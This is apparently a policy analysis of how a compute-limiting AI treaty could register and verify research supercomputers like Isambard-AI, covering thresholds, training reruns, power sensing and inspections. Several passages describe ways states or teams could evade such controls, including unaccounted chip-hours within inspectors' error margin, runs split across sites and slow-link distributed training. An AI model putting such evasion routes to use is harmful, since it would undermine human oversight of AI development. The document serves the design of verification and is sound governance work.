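No published proposal appears to name the NAIRR, EuroHPC, the AIRR or ABCI as permitted computing, or to register academic facilities as a separate class. The closest provisions are more general. Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for safe activities and lighter monitoring of less worrying clusters, whoever owns the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The system would at first cover only large runs, to avoid burdening smaller organizations. Belfield (2025) suggests an international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and usage reports from data centers. Most of the eight proposals that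 Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, but the comparison lists no register or exemption for research.

Treaty designers could still build a research register from existing parts. The hypothetical scheme below applies the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to Isambard-AI. The draft would require the UK to declare the machine anyway. If the operator also joined a research register, it would keep extra records in return for quick decisions on mid-sized training runs and fewer inspectors on site.

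### A scheme for Isambard-AI

The UK would start by declaring the chips and the links between them. The number of chips is already public, and the operator already has a map of the network because it needs one to run the machine. The treaty would also require serial numbers, regular updates and notice of any chip that moves. Inspectors could check a random sample of the 5,448 serial numbers. If 5 percent of the entries were false, a sample of 100 chips would include at least one false entry about 99.4 percent of the time. The declaration should also cover connections out of the building, because a team could use them to train a model jointly with another site.

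UKRI would then map its access routes onto the treaty's bands. The limits would apply to each model instead of each award, because many projects train several models. If the treaty body assumed 8-bit training at 40 percent utilization, a model would reach the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP after 3,500 GPU-hours and the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP after 350,000. DeepSeek achieved only about 15 percent of its chips' 8-bit peak, so few academic teams would exceed the assumed 40 percent.

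| Award | Main review today | Added under the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 10,000 GPU-hours | Staff assessment and partial lottery | No approval if each model stays below 3,500 GPU-hours |
| Rapid Access, 20,000 GPU-hours | One staff member | The same |
| Turing AI fellowship, 500,000 GPU-hours | Selection as a fellow, then a yearly review of needs | Approval for each model above 3,500 GPU-hours; none above 350,000 |
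| Open access call, up to 1.4 million GPU-hours | Review by other applicants | The same as for fellows |
| Sovereign AI, up to 1 million GPU-hours | Government assessment of the company | The same as for fellows |

The machine's software already records which project each job belongs to. Users would also have to label each job with the model it trains, and the software would count all unlabelled jobs in a project as work on one model. A team comparing 200 small models would therefore have a good reason to label its jobs, since they would otherwise be counted as one model. Inspectors could check the labels against a sample of the saved files.

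Award records would also go to an international register. UKRI and the University of Bristol now hold these records, and the UK would need new terms or a new law to send them abroad routinely. Each entry would list the institution, the subject, the hours awarded and used, any starting model and the largest planned run. Full applications could stay in Bristol, where inspectors could read them. Researchers would have good reason to want this, because Article X of the draft would require the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The register would also need entries for time that the British government reserves for itself.

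With these records, the register could add up the computing used to train each model across countries, which the programs do not do now. Suppose a team trains a model for 3,000 GPU-hours in Bristol, then uses the saved file to continue training on a European machine for another 3,000. Each operator would see a run below the limit. The register would show a total of 6,000 GPU-hours, which is above the limit, so the European operator would hold the second job until the team had approval. This would work only if the team honestly reported which model it started from.

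Teams would have to report large runs in advance. At present, reviewers approve a project and leave its individual runs to the team. A fellow who wanted to spend 100,000 GPU-hours on one model would have to submit the code, data and FLOP estimate first. The draft would let the Technical Body approve a set of small changes in advance, so the fellow could adjust some settings during training without applying again. But the draft sets no deadline for the American and Chinese inspectors to decide. The scheme would give them ten working days, EuroHPC JU's target for its Large Scale awards. If they missed the deadline, the case would go to the Executive Council, and the run would still have to wait.

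Finally, the university would have to admit inspectors. British staff run the machine today, and no foreign government has a treaty right to check their work. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Stationing one American and one Chinese inspector in Bristol would be similar. If the Executive Council suspected a violation at any site, it could also order a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

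### Checking the declarations

Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips did the declared work and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines several ways to do this.

One way to check a training run is to repeat part of it. The team saves copies of the model at regular intervals. An inspector picks a copy at random, repeats the training up to the next copy on a trusted machine, and compares the result with the team's copy. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the team faked a tenth of them, 30 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one fake and would use 3 percent of the original computing. Repeating 3 percent of all the work on Isambard-AI would keep about 160 similar chips busy.

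A successful rerun shows that the declared training was real, but the team may have charged too many chip-hours to it and used the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × expected utilization)

Suppose a biology project used 50,000 GPU-hours and declared 3 × 10^22 FLOP of 16-bit training. At 40 percent utilization, that training would account for about 21,000 GPU-hours. The other 29,000 would be enough to train a second model to four times the Monitored Threshold. But the team may instead have slow code that achieves only 17 percent utilization. Baker and colleagues report that utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the hardware. They suggest giving honest operators technical help to reach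 the expected efficiency. On a machine with many inexperienced users, this would also save computing time, though it would mean paying for extra staff.

Physics simulations have no training run to repeat. Baker and colleagues list several options for non-AI work, including moving it to other kinds of chip, classifying it from its code or data traffic, and developing separate checks for it. If the work is not sensitive, the operator can also show it to the inspectors. Academics may find this easiest, since many of them plan to publish their code anyway.

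Power meters might reveal undeclared training. Training repeats the same step many times, so its power use tends to rise and fall regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a verifier who uses a facility's power meter to decide whether the operator has replaced declared inference, the running of finished models, with training. In the model, training and fine-tuning produce a signal at a characteristic frequency, while inference does not. This method would suit a company that had promised only to run chatbots. On Isambard-AI, lawful training would produce the same kind of signal every day, so the signal alone would not show that someone was training a model without declaring it.

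Sensors closer to the chips could help inspectors check whether each job matches its label. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips during training, inference and non-AI work. Some recordings include training hidden within declared inference. Isambard-AI has a different chip, so inspectors would need their own reference recordings. They would also have to search the building for power cables and generators that bypass the meters.

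Power use is still only a rough guide to how much computation took place. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Over a year on Isambard-AI, variation of that size could hide a run at the Strict Threshold.

Limits on the links between chips make large training runs impractical, and would suit only a sealed partition for small projects and the connections out of the building. On the rest of the machine, inspectors could use the bandwidth monitors that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, which would record how much data the chips exchange and reveal tampering. The monitors would not show what the chips were calculating, so inspectors would still need the job records to tell a training run from a large simulation.

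Employees may notice activity that the instruments miss. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators regularly send employees to an office secured by the verifier, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. This needs no new technology, but it works best when many people know about a project, since three loyal engineers could keep a small run secret.

The technical methods will take time. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The UN board reports that expert estimates for monitoring built into the hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to complete impossibility.

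Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for thousands of chips working for several months. Even 2,000 chips working for two months could do about four times the computation of the Strict Threshold and about 400 times the computation of the Monitored Threshold. In its first years, the scheme would therefore depend heavily on inspectors and paper records. It would also be much better at catching prohibited runs than unreported mid-sized runs.

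### Which parts of enforcement fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips is the first task to become impossible. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

A national supercomputer may be small enough for outsiders to miss. Isambard-AI would need roughly 5 megawatts by Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, including a small university cluster. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work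 could trace many of the others and leave perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is the number in about 180 Isambard-AIs.

A research register would not directly help inspectors find hidden chips. It could help indirectly if good records at well-known machines shortened checks on projects such as a sea-ice model in Bristol, leaving inspectors more time to search for undeclared clusters.

Monitoring known chips remains possible at lower thresholds, but it becomes more expensive. If better training methods forced the parties to cut their limits to a third each year, the scheme's limit of 3,500 GPU-hours per model would fall to about 390 after two years. Many Gateway projects would then need approval from two foreign governments. Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is to shut a facility down completely, which would reliably stop a violation but would also stop all the research on the machine.

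### The loophole objection

A state could call a frontier laboratory a research facility and use the lighter rules to hide a prohibited training run. The scheme is less vulnerable to this than a list of exempt buildings, because the same limits would apply to every model, whoever trained it. A facility would also no longer get quick decisions if inspectors' measurements did not match its records.

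The remaining gap is the inspectors' margin of error. If they allowed 2 percent of chip-hours to go unexplained, Isambard-AI could use about 950,000 GPU-hours a year without accounting for them, more than enough for a run at the Strict Threshold. A stricter limit would be hard to apply because honest teams' utilization varies so much. A sealed partition would help, because inspectors would need precise accounts only for the rest of the machine.

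The lighter rules could not cover computing time that a government reserves for itself, so the UK might decide that registration was not worth the trouble.

### Research on methods, and awards that join up

The register would be least effective against research on new training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computing needed to train language models by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Researchers could test a similar idea on models far below the scheme's limits.

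Defenders of the scheme could reply that officials would use the register to identify which projects needed a separate review, whatever their size. The draft agreement would also let inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, while some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. A state could plausibly keep track of the company staff, but tracking everyone who attends the conferences would mean monitoring a good part of academic computer science.

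The reply does not fully answer the objection. A group that lost its time on Isambard-AI could continue on eight chips in its own laboratory, which would be below the draft's limit for declared clusters. Only rules on the research itself could cover that group, and they would intrude much more on academic freedom than a computing register would.

Teams with small awards could also use distributed training to build one model together over the internet. Two sites training a model with seven billion parameters might have to exchange about 14 gigabytes each time they combined their work. An ordinary connection would be too slow for them to do this after every training step, but if a newer method let them exchange updates only every 15 minutes, the traffic would average about 0.12 gigabits a second. The draft agreement treats separate servers as linked when the connections between them exceed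 25 gigabits a second, about 200 times that rate. It also counts chips networked to work together over slower links, but inspectors would first have to discover that the teams were cooperating.

Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training at one. An agreement would then have to cover small data centers too. A shared register would help if it listed all the sites, since inspectors could look for projects in different countries that exchanged files of the same size on a regular schedule. If one of the sites was undeclared, inspectors would see only one side of the exchange, which might look like an ordinary backup.

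### Who would lose out

Countries without a large public machine would gain little from a register of existing ones. The draft agreement could leave them worse off, because the Executive Council could limit production of new AI chips to replacements and modest growth. The UK would keep Isambard-AI, but a country planning its first supercomputer might find few chips for sale.

The parties could require registered facilities to share computing time with researchers from poorer countries. Setting aside 10 percent of Isambard-AI would provide about 4.8 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 477 Gateway-sized awards. The operator could end this access if someone broke the rules, which is much easier than recovering chips from another country. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises all its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology.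 Shared computing time would give poorer countries a similar reason to join. They would still depend on a foreign operator, however, and might reasonably ask for a vote on how it allocates the time.

The draft also gives countries unequal inspection powers. American and Chinese inspectors could block a British training run, but British inspectors could not block an American or Chinese one. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could veto one at its own laboratories. Lighter monitoring of research machines would be hard to defend if the most powerful countries also had the most machines that qualified. The parties could make the agreement fairer by adding other countries to the Executive Council, as the draft allows, and by barring members from voting on inspections of their own sites.

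### The cost to science

Scientists would face delays, extra paperwork and the risk that a foreign reader leaks their unpublished ideas. The inspectors' workload depends mostly on where the parties set the lower threshold. Suppose Isambard-AI hosted 400 projects a year and a tenth of them needed approval for two runs each. Inspectors would make 80 decisions a year, or one or two a week, which seems manageable. If every project needed two approvals, they would make about 15 decisions a week, and each would involve reading code and data from a different field.

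The IAEA has shown that inspectors can monitor many sites. Scher and colleagues report that it oversees more than 700 nuclear facilities using about 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Supercomputers may be harder to monitor this way, because they may start hundreds of different jobs in a day, whereas a seal on a container of uranium can stay in place for months.

The draft requires a shutdown when monitoring is inconclusive, and this would do more damage than the paperwork. A doctoral student might lose a year's work because of a dispute about someone else's project. The scheme should therefore let inspectors stop one project or disconnect one part of the machine before they shut down the whole machine. The operator would need a tested way to do this, which it could develop from its existing power to lock users out.

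Some researchers would benefit, because labelled jobs and saved copies would make results easier to reproduce, and help with slow code would let teams do more with the same award. These benefits would probably not persuade a group with sensitive data or a valuable idea, and some groups would move their work to clusters below the threshold.

### One rule for every data center

A treaty could apply the same rules to every large cluster instead of keeping a research register. Nobody would then have to decide what counts as research, and a state would gain nothing by labeling a company's cluster as a university's. Miotti's draft treaty comes close to this approach by capping the computation behind any AI system.

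However, a uniform rule could waste the information that public programs already collect. Inspectors would start with the same suspicion of a facility whose operators can identify every user and purpose as of one that rents bare servers to unknown customers. A rule strict enough for the second facility would impose checks that the first might not need, while a looser rule could let the second facility's operators hide too much.

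Under an agreement, any operator that kept the required records and passed the inspectors' checks could get quick decisions, whether or not it did research. Isambard-AI would probably qualify sooner than most private clusters because it already has many of these records. A cloud company could qualify later by collecting the same information from its customers. This seems better than a register reserved for academic facilities because it keeps most of the benefits and removes the incentive to dispute what counts as research.

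### An internationally run facility

The other option is for several states to build and run a research machine together. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because members of a joint institution usually learn enough to tell whether anyone is misusing the shared resources. They compare this to the European Coal and Steel Community, in which former enemies put two industries important for war under common control. At a joint computing center, American, Chinese and British staff could watch the same logs and approve the same jobs, so no single government would control all the evidence.

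The host country's government could still seize the machine, though it could hardly do so in secret with foreign staff in the building. A joint center would also take years to plan and build, and scientists would still want their national machines. If the center replaced those machines, EuroHPC users alone would need tens of thousands of chips there.

Some proposals would also let a joint institution train models above the limit that applies to everyone else. That would be hard to justify if the limit is meant to prevent models that nobody knows how to control, because shared ownership by several governments would not make such a model safer. A joint research center should therefore follow the same limits as Isambard-AI unless its members have good evidence that a particular larger model is safe.

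A smaller joint center could support the other arrangements by letting states repeat samples of one another's training runs. The UN board and Harack and colleagues both describe shared or neutral data centers for confidential checks of this kind. Between checks, the center could give computing time to researchers from countries without a large machine. Repeating Isambard-AI's samples would occupy about 160 chips, so a center with 500 could check that machine and still offer about 3 million GPU-hours a year for research.
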